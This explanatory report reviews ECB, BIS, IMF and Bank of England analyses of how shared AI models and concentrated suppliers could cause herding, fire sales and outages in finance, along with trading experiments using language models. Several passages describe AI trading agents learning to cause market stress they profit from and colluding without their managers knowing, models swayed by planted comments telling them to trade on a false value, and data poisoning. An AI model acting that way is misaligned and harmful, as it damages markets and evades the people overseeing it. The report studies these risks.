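# Central bank and IMF analyses of AI, herding and concentration in finance

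## What did the four institutions examine, and on what evidence?

In 2024 and 2025 the European Central Bank, the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England each examined whether wide use of artificial intelligence (AI) could destabilise the financial system. All four were concerned about herding and supplier concentration. Herding occurs when many market participants take the same position or make the same trade at the same time, in this case because they use similar models and data. Supplier concentration is the dependence of many financial firms on a few providers of AI models, data or cloud computing.

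The institutions differ considerably in their power over firms. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the euro area and directly supervises its largest banks, so it can order one of those banks to change how it manages risk, but it cannot give a hedge fund the same order. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is owned by central banks. It does research and hosts the committees that draft international standards, but it has no regulatory powers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments and monitors their economies, and national authorities do not have to follow its advice on finance. At the Bank of England, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) did the work. It is responsible for risks to the UK financial system as a whole and can give directions and recommendations to the regulators that deal with firms.

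All four institutions examined systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer supply households and businesses with payments, credit and insurance. Microprudential regulation checks that each firm is sound, while macroprudential policy protects the stability of the whole system, because sound firms can still do damage together. Suppose twenty funds have bought the same bond with borrowed money, and each has a sensible rule to sell if the price drops by 5 per cent. The rule protects a fund's investors when one fund sells, but if all twenty sell on the same afternoon they cause a fire sale, in which forced selling lowers the price and so forces further selling. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the FPC attributes such outcomes to firms that lack the information or the incentive to consider how their decisions affect the system.

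### Four documents in eleven months

*The rise of artificial intelligence*, a special feature in the ECB's May 2024 Financial Stability Review, offers a conceptual framework and very little measurement. Leitner, Singh and their two colleagues, all ECB staff, focus mostly on foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks, and on the generative AI built on them. They first look for benefits and faults within a single firm, in the training data, the model and the firm's use of it. Then they consider how a fault could spread from one firm to the whole system.

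Leitner and colleagues acknowledge that any such discussion is "largely based on conjecture". Their data address the question only indirectly. A survey of the banks that the ECB supervises found that most used traditional AI, but it dates from the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and does not cover generative AI. For suppliers, the article relies on start-up funding. Four companies received just over half of the private money that larger AI start-ups had raised by the end of 2023. This is only a rough guide to whose models banks buy, and it leaves out technology companies that are already listed on the stock market. Leitner and colleagues conclude that whether AI becomes a systemic problem depends on how widely firms adopt it and how many suppliers provide it, and they think both are difficult to predict.

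The BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024) followed on 25 June, as a chapter of its Annual Economic Report. Most of it concerns productivity, jobs, inflation and central banks' own use of AI, for instance to detect money laundering or to estimate the state of the economy before official statistics arrive. Only one short paragraph covers herding. If market participants rely on "the same handful of algorithms", and those algorithms act without human intervention and faster than any human could, their behaviour could become more procyclical, reinforcing the direction in which markets are already moving. The paragraph lists herding, runs and fire sales among the possible results. It presents no data of its own, and its footnote cites earlier policy papers and academic studies, several of them about collusion between pricing algorithms. The chapter's main conclusion is that central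 banks should pool data, tools and experience. Shin's speech presenting the chapter five days later, *Artificial Intelligence and the economy* (2024), also emphasised central banks' roles as guardians of stability and users of AI.

The IMF did the most empirical work of the four institutions and covered the narrowest field. Eleven of its staff wrote a chapter of the October 2024 Global Financial Stability Report on trading, investment and asset allocation in capital markets, largely leaving out bank lending. They examined patent filings, job advertisements, the portfolios of AI-run funds and trading records. They also held many meetings with banks, asset managers, exchanges, AI vendors and academics, collected detailed responses from 27 stakeholders, and consulted 10 capital market supervisors in advanced and emerging economies. They judged that the use of AI in these markets was still "relatively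 nascent" and that the risks to stability "appear contained", and they expected larger changes in the medium to long term.

The 27 responses came from people directly involved in AI, who presumably know what their firms are doing, but they were not a random sample, and the staff themselves called the exercise qualitative. Herding and market concentration were a key concern. This is good evidence of what practitioners expected to go wrong, but it does not show that firms' models were converging.

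The Bank of England paper of 9 April 2025 is the only one of the four that gives the view of a policymaking committee, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which can act on it. The FPC looked at AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers (whom to lend to, what to charge for cover), AI in financial markets, disruption among AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. It drew on supervisors' dealings with firms, conversations with traders, and a survey that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator of firms' conduct. In the 2024 survey, firms reported that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some autonomous decision-making but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. About half said they only partly understood the AI they used.

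Those are the best adoption figures in any of the four documents, though the FPC acknowledged that some sectors were under-represented and planned to correct this. But counting the firms that use AI to inform trades doesn't show whether their models would herd, for example by selling the same asset on the same day. The FPC found it highly uncertain how the technology and its use would develop, and chose to build up its monitoring before deciding whether new measures were needed.

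### The ECB's two amplifiers

The most reusable idea in the four documents is the ECB article's account of how a fault in one firm becomes a system-wide problem. Leitner and colleagues name two amplifiers: supplier concentration and technological penetration, which is how widely, and for how many tasks, financial firms use AI.

An invented example shows why the two matter together. Take 100 banks, and suppose that some of them let an AI model decide on loans. Their custom is spread evenly over the available suppliers, and one supplier's model turns out to have a serious flaw. The number of banks that the flaw reaches is then:

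| | Ten suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 banks use AI for loans | 1 bank | 10 banks |
| 90 of the 100 banks use AI for loans | 9 banks | 90 banks |

In the top left corner, only one bank and its supervisor have to deal with the flaw. Leitner and colleagues expect risks to stay at the level of individual institutions in this case. With one supplier but few users, every user suffers, but 90 banks carry on lending. With many users but ten suppliers, a flaw hurts nine banks, and their customers can go to the other 91. In the bottom right corner, the only case where the same mistake affects most of the country's lending at once, hardly any banks are left to take over the business. The ECB article describes only the two extremes in words; the mixed cases follow from its definitions.

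Leitner and colleagues expect that where both amplifiers are high, decisions across the system would share the same biases and technical weaknesses, and its daily operations would depend on a few companies whose failure could stop them all. They add that firm-level risk may become systemic gradually but need not do so linearly. In the example, losing nine lenders is probably much less than a tenth as bad as losing ninety. The same amplifiers also apply to benefits, since a shared model that is better than what banks used before improves lending at all of them.

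Concentration can make faults larger without making them more common. If every supplier is equally likely to have a fault in a given year, ten suppliers will together have about ten times as many faults as one, each affecting a tenth as many banks. The average number of banks affected is the same, but with a single supplier the harm comes all at once, which macroprudential policy is meant to prevent.

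The scheme counts suppliers, which is an imperfect way to measure how many different models are in use. The FPC points out that traders could end up in the same positions because they share data sets or converge on similar designs. A free, open-source model spares a bank from depending on a vendor that might go bankrupt, but it can still put the same error into hundreds of banks. So a market with many suppliers may be safe from outages and still be exposed to herding.

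### What "concentration" means

The documents use "concentration" in several senses. Supplier concentration, the amplifier in the ECB's analysis, concerns the companies that sell AI models, data and computing to finance. Leitner and colleagues also discuss concentration among financial firms. They reason that AI requires large upfront investments and favors firms that already have the most data, so smaller banks may fall behind and drop out. The remaining banks could be too big to fail, meaning that the collapse of any one would severely damage the rest of the economy. The IMF also considers concentration of trading. On Euronext, a European exchange group, a small number of participants account for much of the share trading, a pattern IMF staff associate with markets where algorithms do a lot of the trading.

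Herding, market concentration and vendor concentration can occur separately. Thousands of small banks could all rent the same model, while three giant banks could each build their own. The IMF's outreach grouped "herding and market concentration" into one answer and listed vendor concentration as another, so only the vendor answer directly addresses whether practitioners fear dependence on suppliers.

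None of these meanings covers the high share prices of AI companies or how much of the stock market a few of them make up. A fall in those shares could hurt investors badly even if no bank or fund used AI.

### Where the argument came from

Most of the reasoning was several years old by 2024. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions are not binding. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services*, which the FSB published in 2017 and called a horizon-scanning piece, already warned that if an important group of institutions relies on the same data and algorithmic strategies, a shock could hit the group "as if it were a single node", even if it consists of thousands of legally independent firms. The report also foresaw dependence on a few large technology companies outside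 the reach of financial regulators. It noted that machine learning could instead produce more varied strategies, and that an earlier FSB group had found no evidence of convergence among the algorithms of robo-advisers, which manage savers' money automatically.

Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, applied the argument to deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI. Gary Gensler was then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Gensler and Bailey argued that broad adoption could make the financial system more uniform and interconnected while leaving gaps in regulation. They identified data as one of five routes to fragility. In a passage quoted in MIT Sloan's summary, they expected models built on the same data sets to make highly correlated predictions,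 and so to cause crowding and herding.

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, which first appeared online in August 2021, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) gave a reason why firms could converge even without a common supplier. AI is very good at finding the best available method of managing risk, so firms that all look for the best method will settle on a small set of similar ones. This works well most of the time but leaves every firm exposed to the same surprise. Good results in calm years also build trust, which encourages firms to take more risk. In an earlier draft, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019) compared the outcome to a monoculture in nature, where a single threat affects every member in a similar way.

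The agreement among the four institutions in 2024 and 2025 is some evidence for the argument, but they did not reach it independently, because they drew on some of the same sources. The ECB and IMF texts both cite the FSB report. The BIS, the IMF and the FPC all cite Gensler and Bailey, and the FPC cites Daníelsson and colleagues too. The FPC also reports herding and market concentration as the top risk in the IMF's outreach, so a finding in two of the four documents rests on the same handful of practitioners.

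### The 2024 view of what AI could do

Leitner and colleagues mention the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability, and say that such models do not fundamentally understand the logic of their text. The BIS judged that AI could not yet do tasks requiring logical reasoning and judgement. Both rely on the same January 2024 BIS bulletin by Perez-Cruz and Shin. In their test, models solved a well-known logic puzzle perfectly in its original wording but made mistakes when the names and dates changed.

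That view is out of date, because the leading models of late 2026 can reason through problems far harder than the puzzle. The herding argument mostly still holds, since it depends on models being similar more than on their reasoning badly. Two funds will sell together whenever their models reach the same answer from the same data, and that answer may well be correct. The argument from Daníelsson and colleagues requires good models, because the models' success leads everyone to the same method. The concern about suppliers also remains, because an outage stops good and poor models alike, and more firms will have come to depend on the good ones.

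Some of these arguments weaken as models improve. The ECB article's case depends partly on shared errors, such as biased or invented output that distorts prices, and better models should make fewer of them. One warning in the 2019 draft by Daníelsson and colleagues depends on the premise that AI cannot reason about events it has not seen, which is much harder to maintain now. A model that can reason about a new kind of crisis might notice that a trade has become crowded and avoid it. It might also learn, as the FPC feared, that market stress is profitable, and act to cause it.

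## How could AI make investors trade alike, and does it?

The fear is that many funds will rent the same AI model or build their own models on the same data. The models would then respond to news in similar ways, so a surprise rise in inflation would lead most of them to mark down the same bonds. The funds would drift into similar positions, and few people would have reason to notice while markets were calm. In a shock, the models might all recommend selling the same asset, or shut down because prices had moved outside the range their designers planned for, and the usual buyers would disappear. Prices would fall further, forcing funds that had borrowed to sell in a fire sale regardless of what their models recommended.

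Firms commonly set limits that shut their algorithms down. In a Dutch survey of energy traders that the IMF cites, 14 of 15 limited the positions their algorithms could take, and 13 set price limits. If many firms hit their limits in the same minute, they withdraw from the market together.

IMF staff expected AI to make investors' strategies more varied in calm markets but more alike in stressed ones. In calm markets, models may find opportunities that people have missed. After a bad shock, the same models could all move into safe assets at once. If that is right, data from calm years are a poor guide to AI's effect in a crisis.

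### Ten funds and a 5 per cent fall

An invented example shows how selling together differs from selling alone. Ten funds each hold 100 of assets, bought with 80 of debt and 20 of their own capital. Each fund's leverage (assets divided by capital) is 5, the most its lenders allow. Prices fall by 5 per cent, leaving each fund with assets of 95. It still owes 80, so its capital is 15, which supports only 75 of assets. It must sell 20 of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt.

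Suppose that every 100 of sales lowers prices by a further 1 per cent.

| | One fund sells | All ten sell |
|---|---|---|
| First sale by each fund | 20 | 20 |
| Total sold | 20 | 200 |
| Further fall in prices | 0.2% | 2% |
| Loss on the 75 that each seller still holds | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Second sale by each fund | 0.6 | 6 |

The second sale is four times the loss, because each unit of lost capital had supported five units of assets and the loss has already removed one of them. Later rounds get smaller. A fund selling alone sells about 20.6 in total, whereas ten funds selling together sell about 28 each and push prices down by roughly 2.8 per cent on top of the original 5 per cent.

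The result depends heavily on how many buyers remain. If each 100 of sales lowered prices by 3.3 per cent instead of 1, the second round of selling would be as large as the first. So algorithms that stop buying can do as much harm as those that sell.

Ten human managers with the same bonds and the same lenders would get the same result without AI. AI matters if it makes all ten more likely to hold the same asset, or less likely to find buyers when they sell. It could also reduce these risks. The FPC, in the Bank of England paper, suggests that better use of data could leave fewer leveraged firms exposed to a price fall. In the example, if a fund had kept its leverage at 4, the shock would raise it to 4.75 and the fund would not have to sell anything. The FPC also takes up a Financial Stability Board suggestion that asset managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, which would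 make holdings less alike.

### Imitation and common inputs

Traders can make the same trade for two reasons. One is imitation, where a trader sees others selling, concludes that they know something, and sells even though their own information suggests they shouldn't. The other is common inputs, where traders who don't watch each other still sell together because they give the same data to the same model.

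In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who both work in the Federal Reserve System, use "herding" only for imitation. They distinguish it from what earlier economists called spurious herding, where many traders' private information happens to coincide. The central banks use the word more broadly, for both imitation and spurious herding.

A fire sale does the same damage whether it comes from common inputs or from imitation, but the remedies differ. Giving funds different models would weaken the effect of common inputs but do much less about imitation, since ten different models can all react to the same falling price. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues formally that where agents follow the crowd, diversity of models does not solve the problem, but independence of the environment in which they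 interact helps.

### The IMF's market data

IMF staff found four patterns in market data, but only part of one bears on herding, and that part comes from three small funds.

Some evidence comes from exchange-traded funds whose portfolios an AI system selects and rebalances. These funds replaced their holdings much faster than other exchange-traded funds did. Three of them increased their turnover in March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, which the staff treat as some evidence of procyclical trading. This evidence is thin, because the whole category held less than $1 billion, far too little to move the market. Turnover also counts both purchases and sales, so the three funds could have traded more while taking opposite sides. A footnote in the same chapter, however, cites a 2022 study by Chen and Ren in which AI-run mutual funds had lower turnover than funds run by people. A proper test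 of herding would compare what the funds bought and sold each day.

The second pattern is that traders seem to have got faster at correctly reading the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings, which are long and dense. IMF staff compared 15 releases from before the 2017 publication of the research paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 15 from after it. They used only releases that moved the S&P 500 share index by more than 0.2 per cent within 15 minutes. In the later group, the move in the first 45 seconds was a better guide to where the index stood after 15 minutes. But such language models came into wide use only years after 2017, and steady improvement in older text-reading software could explain the change. One fast, accurate firm could also move the index in the right direction without other investors trading alike.

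The order data concern liquidity, or how easily investors can trade without moving the price. High-frequency traders constantly post and cancel orders, so many cancellations suggest they are active. When expected volatility was higher, cancellations fell relative to completed trades, and hidden orders, which large investors use to avoid moving the price in a thin market, became more common. This fits the idea that automated traders withdraw under stress. In the fund example, such a withdrawal would make the price fall further for each 100 sold. However, the data do not separate AI from simpler algorithms or show whether the traders who withdrew had held similar positions.

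The last pattern, which also concerns liquidity, is reassuring. IMF staff examined five-minute prices for 235 US stocks from 2007 to 2024 and found that sudden jumps in individual stocks had become rarer. They think algorithmic trading may have helped. But their measure excludes jumps that coincide with a jump in the whole market, which is the kind a general rush to sell would cause.

### What trading firms were doing with AI

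The first steps of the sequence, shared models and similar positions, are easier to check because researchers can ask firms what they use. The FPC spoke to principal trading firms, which trade their own money, often at high speed, and to hedge funds that follow systematic rules. Most used AI to predict prices, relying on established methods such as decision trees, with some use of neural networks. They generally ran these as rules-based systems with a person involved.

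Two of the FPC's findings count against herding among these firms, at least in early 2025. The firms mostly built their models in-house, so they were not all renting the same one, and their experiments had not shown any technique to be clearly best. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that firms converge because they all look for the best method, but this argument is weaker where no method is clearly best.

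Shared data is a more plausible way for AI to make investors trade alike. The FPC singled out shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives as markets with plenty of good historical data, and firms there presumably train on much the same price history. Unlike high-speed traders, investment managers have begun to use generative AI to find signals in text, and financial firms generally depend on outside vendors for the largest language models.

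Fully autonomous trading was still experimental. Choosing when and how much to trade, while allowing for other traders' reactions and staying within legal and risk limits, takes far more training data than predicting a price. Practitioners told the IMF that they expected to keep a person in the loop for another three to five years. Human review would slow a sell-off and might stop an absurd trade, but it would not necessarily prevent herding, because many portfolio managers can each approve the same sensible-looking sale.

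### Could models learn to cause stress, or to collude?

More autonomous AI raises a different concern. The FPC draws on a 2024 speech by Jonathan Hall, one of its members, who explored a market in which autonomous AI traders are common. Such a market might absorb information better than one shaped by people but be less resilient to shocks. The FPC warns that models in such a market might learn to cause the stress they profit from, and to collude without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

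Simulations provide evidence for collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, modeled a market in which a few speculators have private information about an asset's value, then replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs. These programs start with no information about the market and repeat whatever has earned them money. Yang (2025), discussing the paper, identifies the method as Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running score for each action in each situation. Q-learning is much simpler than a language model.

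An informed speculator faces a trade-off. A large order earns more at once, but it moves the price and so gives the information away. If all the speculators trade cautiously, they share larger profits for longer, but each is tempted to trade harder than the rest. Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned to hold back anyway, and earned more than competition would have allowed, by two routes:

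- **Price triggers.** Each program trades cautiously until the price moves in a way that suggests a rival has traded hard, and then trades hard itself. The prospect of retaliation keeps everyone cautious. This works when there is little random trading to obscure what rivals are doing, and when many other investors trade without regard to information about the asset's value.
- **Over-pruning.** A program tries an aggressive trade, loses money through bad luck, and drops that strategy for good. If all the programs discard aggressive strategies in this way, they all end up cautious, without any threat of retaliation.

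Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues themselves rule out agreement, communication and intent. That objection matters a good deal to a prosecutor but less for prices, which carry less information when the best-informed traders hold back, whatever their reason. The simulations support the claim that trading programs can learn parallel behaviour that nobody designed. They leave open whether such behaviour would cause a crash, since holding back together is very different from selling together.

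A simulation by Fan, Pelger and Yu, which the IMF chapter reports, comes closer to showing instability. (Pelger was an external adviser on the chapter.) One well-informed learning program controlled an eighth of the market's buying power, and a varying number of less-informed programs shared the rest equally. The informed program could start a price trend that the others learned to follow, producing a small bubble. This was most likely with two less-informed programs. With more of them, manipulation became harder and the price moved closer to the asset's true value.

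### Experiments with language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models as traders. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, replacing the original 32 finance professionals in London with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier trades, and states what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader is herding if it would buy in both cases because most others have bought.

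In one version of the experiment, the price adjusts fully to every trade, so following the crowd is never profitable. Hansen and Lee found that the models followed their own signals in 61 per cent of decisions, against 46 per cent for the professionals, and never herded. In another version, the market maker, who sets the price, is unsure whether there is any news, so the price lags behind the information in the trades and following the crowd is sometimes profitable. The models then followed their signals in 97 per cent of decisions, against 51 per cent for the professionals, and again never herded, although herding was the more profitable choice in 37 per cent of decisions.

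The models traded independently because they mistakenly ignored what earlier trades revealed about the asset's value. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 used only the signal's accuracy and valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Counting the earlier trades would have given values of 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, an improvement that a firm tuning a model for profit would want.

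Hansen and Lee then simulated longer markets using these patterns of behaviour. Prices typically reached the true value faster with the profit-guided models than with people or the unguided models. In a few runs, however, the herd still formed around a wrong signal and the price stayed badly wrong, which matters to regulators concerned with rare disasters.

The most important difference between the experiment and the trading that central banks fear seems to be that the experiment gives traders separate signals, while funds that feed the same news to the same model effectively share one. Liu, in slides discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asks what would count as private information for an AI trader, given that almost everything available to it is public. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that using AI to interpret news could make signals more alike. One of their variations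 illustrates the risk. When they made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, whichever trader's position it took. The newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that no experiment has yet tested whether models imitate other traders more when markets are under stress.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain, which left each model's own leaning, such as a tendency to chase trends. Independent leanings would cancel out across many traders. The variance of the average leaning is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ², where σ² is the variance of one model's leaning, ρ is the average correlation between models and N is the number of traders.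 Adding traders shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the second term, so even an unlimited number of traders would remove only about half of the variance.

More capable models had more strongly correlated leanings, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. If this holds up, spreading business across several providers would do little to prevent herding. However, the seven models form only 21 pairs, and many of those pairs share a model, so the relationship needs to be tested on more models.

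In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, correlated trading did no harm while the language models had good information. The more random traders the models replaced, the closer prices came to true value. The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, which is below chance. This is the clearest experimental support for the central banks' argument, but the test was severe. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower value, no source contradicted them, and the study compared the models with random traders rather than with people reading the same false news.

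Other experiments suggest that results depend on which models trade. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreates a standard laboratory market with six traders and 50 periods, and reports that behaviour differed widely across language models. It suggests that earlier experiments may have produced calmer results because researchers had tried so few kinds of agent. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), traders in an all-AI market showed many of the behavioural patterns familiar from human investors, but acted more directly on their stated expectations. Models that share a gloomy forecast may therefore sell sooner than people, who often wait before acting on one.

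There is little evidence from trading with real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) covers a tournament in which AI agents traded crypto tokens for their owners. It reports 3,878 sell cascades, in each of which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. All the agents ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3, but their behaviour varied considerably with the strategies their owners had set. The paper does not isolate a cause for the cascades. The accounts may have sold together because they shared a model, because they reacted to one another, or because the token was collapsing and any trader would have sold.

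## How could a shared model or supplier turn one fault into many?

A shared model or supplier can also cause harm outside trading. A flaw in a shared model makes many lenders or insurers misjudge the same risk, and they may not notice for years because the software runs normally and bad loans take time to default. An outage or cyberattack at a supplier stops services at many firms and is obvious within minutes. A backup supplier helps a bank through an outage but doesn't fix an error the bank hasn't noticed.

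### A shared flaw in lending and insurance

In the Bank of England paper, the FPC describes how a flaw could spread through lending. Many firms build on the same open-source component or data library, which contains an undetected error. The error leads them all to underestimate a risk, so they lend too much, too cheaply, to the same kind of borrower. When those borrowers default, several of the largest firms lose money together. They then lend less to everyone, or customers and investors lose confidence and the trouble spreads further.

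In an invented example, ten banks each have 100 of loans and 10 of capital, and each aims to keep its capital at a tenth of its loans. Each has lent 20 to restaurants, using a shared model that predicts 2 in every 100 of these loans will fail, and each charges enough interest to cover those losses. Instead, 7 in every 100 fail, and the banks recover nothing. The extra failures cost each bank 1, leaving it with 9 of capital, which supports 90 of loans. It has about 99, so it must cut lending by about 9. Many of the customers who lose credit have no connection to restaurants.

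Because all ten banks are in the same position, 90 of credit disappears from a market of 1,000 and no other bank can replace it. Banks with capital to spare could absorb the loss without cutting lending, which is one reason regulators require capital buffers.

The usual warning signs may also be missing. A bank that charges far less than its rivals has reason to check its model, but if the rivals use the same component, their prices will be similar. A bank with a better model would charge restaurants more and, at first, lose their business. Some lenders use AI both to price loans and to decide how much money to set aside for bad ones. If the same error affected both decisions, they would charge too little for the loans and have too little set aside to cover the losses.

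A model can also overestimate a risk. If every insurer's model wrongly rates the same households as high-risk, those households cannot get a better offer by shopping around. The FPC notes that such errors could lead to legal challenges and compensation, and all the insurers would face those costs at about the same time.

In early 2025 the FPC thought that AI use in credit risk management was, overall, still at an early stage, while insurers already used AI widely for pricing and underwriting. Lenders that used AI often chose gradient boosting, an established technique that combines many small decision trees. It made up 32 per cent of all AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, compared with 10 per cent for models of the type behind ChatGPT. A bank can train a gradient boosting model itself, so at that stage a common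 error in lending was more likely to come from shared data or code than from a language model. In a 2026 reply to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England said AI adoption was moving into credit risk assessment.

### How far the comparison with 2008 holds

The FPC says this type of scenario occurred in the 2008 financial crisis, when collective mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble. That part of the comparison is sound, because even without AI, many institutions misjudged the same mortgages at the same time.

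The comparison with 2008 is weaker on how the losses spread. They spread so far in 2008 because banks and funds had borrowed heavily to buy mortgage securities, and had to renew much of that borrowing every few days or weeks. When lenders could no longer tell who held the bad securities, they stopped renewing the loans. Institutions, including some with modest losses, then had to sell assets quickly or fail.

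A shared AI error need not involve any of this. In the restaurant case, the banks hold the loans themselves and lose a tenth of their capital, which gives depositors little reason to panic. This leads to a credit squeeze, which is costly but much slower than a run. The damage from a shared error therefore depends heavily on who holds the loans and how they paid for them.

An AI error could still affect banks' funding directly. The FPC mentions that heavy reliance on AI in risk management might leave firms less prepared to meet sudden demands for cash. If ten banks relied on one model that wrongly predicted their depositors would stay, all ten would need cash in the same week, which would resemble 2008 much more closely than a batch of bad restaurant loans would.

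### Why a few suppliers dominate

Developing a leading AI model has high upfront costs. The BIS chapter lists data storage, staff, gathering and cleaning data, and developing algorithms. After that initial spending, adding another unit of data costs almost nothing. IMF staff point out that the total cost of training a leading model has risen even though each unit of computing has become much cheaper, because these models need so much more of it. Only a supplier with thousands of customers can spread that cost thinly.

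The BIS describes another advantage of size, which it calls "data gravity". A company that is already better at collecting and analysing data can train better tools, and as people use those tools they create more data that the company can use to improve them. This effect is weaker where customers forbid a supplier to train on their data. Banks have good reason to do so because of their duties of confidentiality.

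New AI developers can still gain users in finance. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, became widely known around the start of 2025. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 15 per cent of financial firms said they used DeepSeek's models, compared with 11 per cent for Amazon's.

In the same report, three BIS economists divide the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and the applications people use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell both cloud computing and models. A bank might buy models from two vendors and later discover that both run on the same cloud.

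### When a supplier fails

The FPC imagines banks relying on suppliers' models to deal with customers. If one or more widely used models went down, many banks might be unable to deliver vital services, such as payments that must arrive by a deadline. The harm would be worst if the banks could not switch suppliers quickly.

The FPC's real example is a July 2024 IT failure that did not involve AI. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed software update, which caused outages around the world and interrupted important banking and payment services. A routine mistake at a company outside finance affected many financial firms at once. Because the interruptions were short, the episode is better evidence that such a failure can spread than that it would cause a financial crisis.

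IMF staff suggest that if capital markets rely too heavily on a few AI providers, the failure of those providers could cause stress similar to the failure of a clearing house. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and guarantees that each receives what the other owes. Traders could not replace a clearing house overnight, and they might not be able to replace their AI supplier either. But a clearing house also holds its members' collateral and owes them money, so its collapse could cause them direct losses, while an AI supplier owes its customers little beyond the service. An AI supplier's failure would be dangerous because it could leave customers unable to trade or measure their risks on a day when they badly needed to.

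In a hypothetical example, ten firms each face a 1 per cent chance that their AI supplier is down on any given day. They either use ten suppliers that fail independently or all use the same one.

| | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms down per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

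If ten firms each use a different supplier, at least one firm stops on about 35 days a year, but its customers can nearly always turn to another firm. If all ten share one supplier, they stop on only three or four days a year, but all at the same time.

The result for ten suppliers assumes that they fail independently, which may not be realistic. Suppose all ten suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, and the cloud accounts for half of each supplier's risk. All ten firms would then stop together on about 0.5 per cent of days, or nearly two days a year, even though each firm uses a different supplier.

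A large supplier may also be more reliable than a small one. If the shared supplier failed on only 0.1 per cent of days, the expected number of firms down on a given day would drop to 0.01, and all ten would stop about once in three years. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose ten firms on one day than to lose one firm on each of ten days.

A firm that could switch instantly to a second, independent supplier with the same 1 per cent risk would be down on only one day in 10,000. But if all ten firms had chosen the same backup, that supplier would have to take on all their work within minutes.

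The IMF chapter cites Parametrix Insurance figures showing about 205 hours of critical cloud disruption in 2023, up from 134 in 2022. These hours include severe slowdowns as well as complete failures, and a fault in one service, such as storage, would not have stopped every customer.

Cyberattacks make simultaneous failure more likely, because attackers choose their targets. Firms that run the same model share its security weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them. An attacker could also plant a shared flaw by tampering with the model's training data, which is known as data poisoning. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reported that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had warned that AI models were getting better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Defenders can use AI too, and the FPC considered the overall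 effect uncertain.

### How dependent firms have become

Four companies received just over half of the funding in the ECB's measure of supplier concentration, which uses a narrow sample. Leitner and colleagues counted only start-ups that sold general-purpose AI platforms and had raised at least €100 million. They regard the result as a lower limit for generative AI because the total includes money raised before the recent boom, although the sample omits listed companies such as Google.

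In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of financial firms, outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022. When firms named their main suppliers, the three most common suppliers of models received 44 per cent of mentions, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The top three's share rose from 25 to 33 per cent for data and slipped to 73 per cent for cloud computing. These shares are based on mentions, so a supplier used for a minor office chatbot counts as much as one used for a bank's lending decisions.

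The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), suggests that outside suppliers now provide a larger share of firms' most important AI systems. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, puts that share at 53 per cent, compared with about a third implied by the published breakdown for 2024. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays further results from the *Financial Times*: three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, only 24 per cent of firms said they knew their outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about safety. Firms that rely on such assurances seem unlikely to find a shared flaw in a supplier's model. About 100 firms responded, and all described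 themselves, so small changes between surveys mean little.

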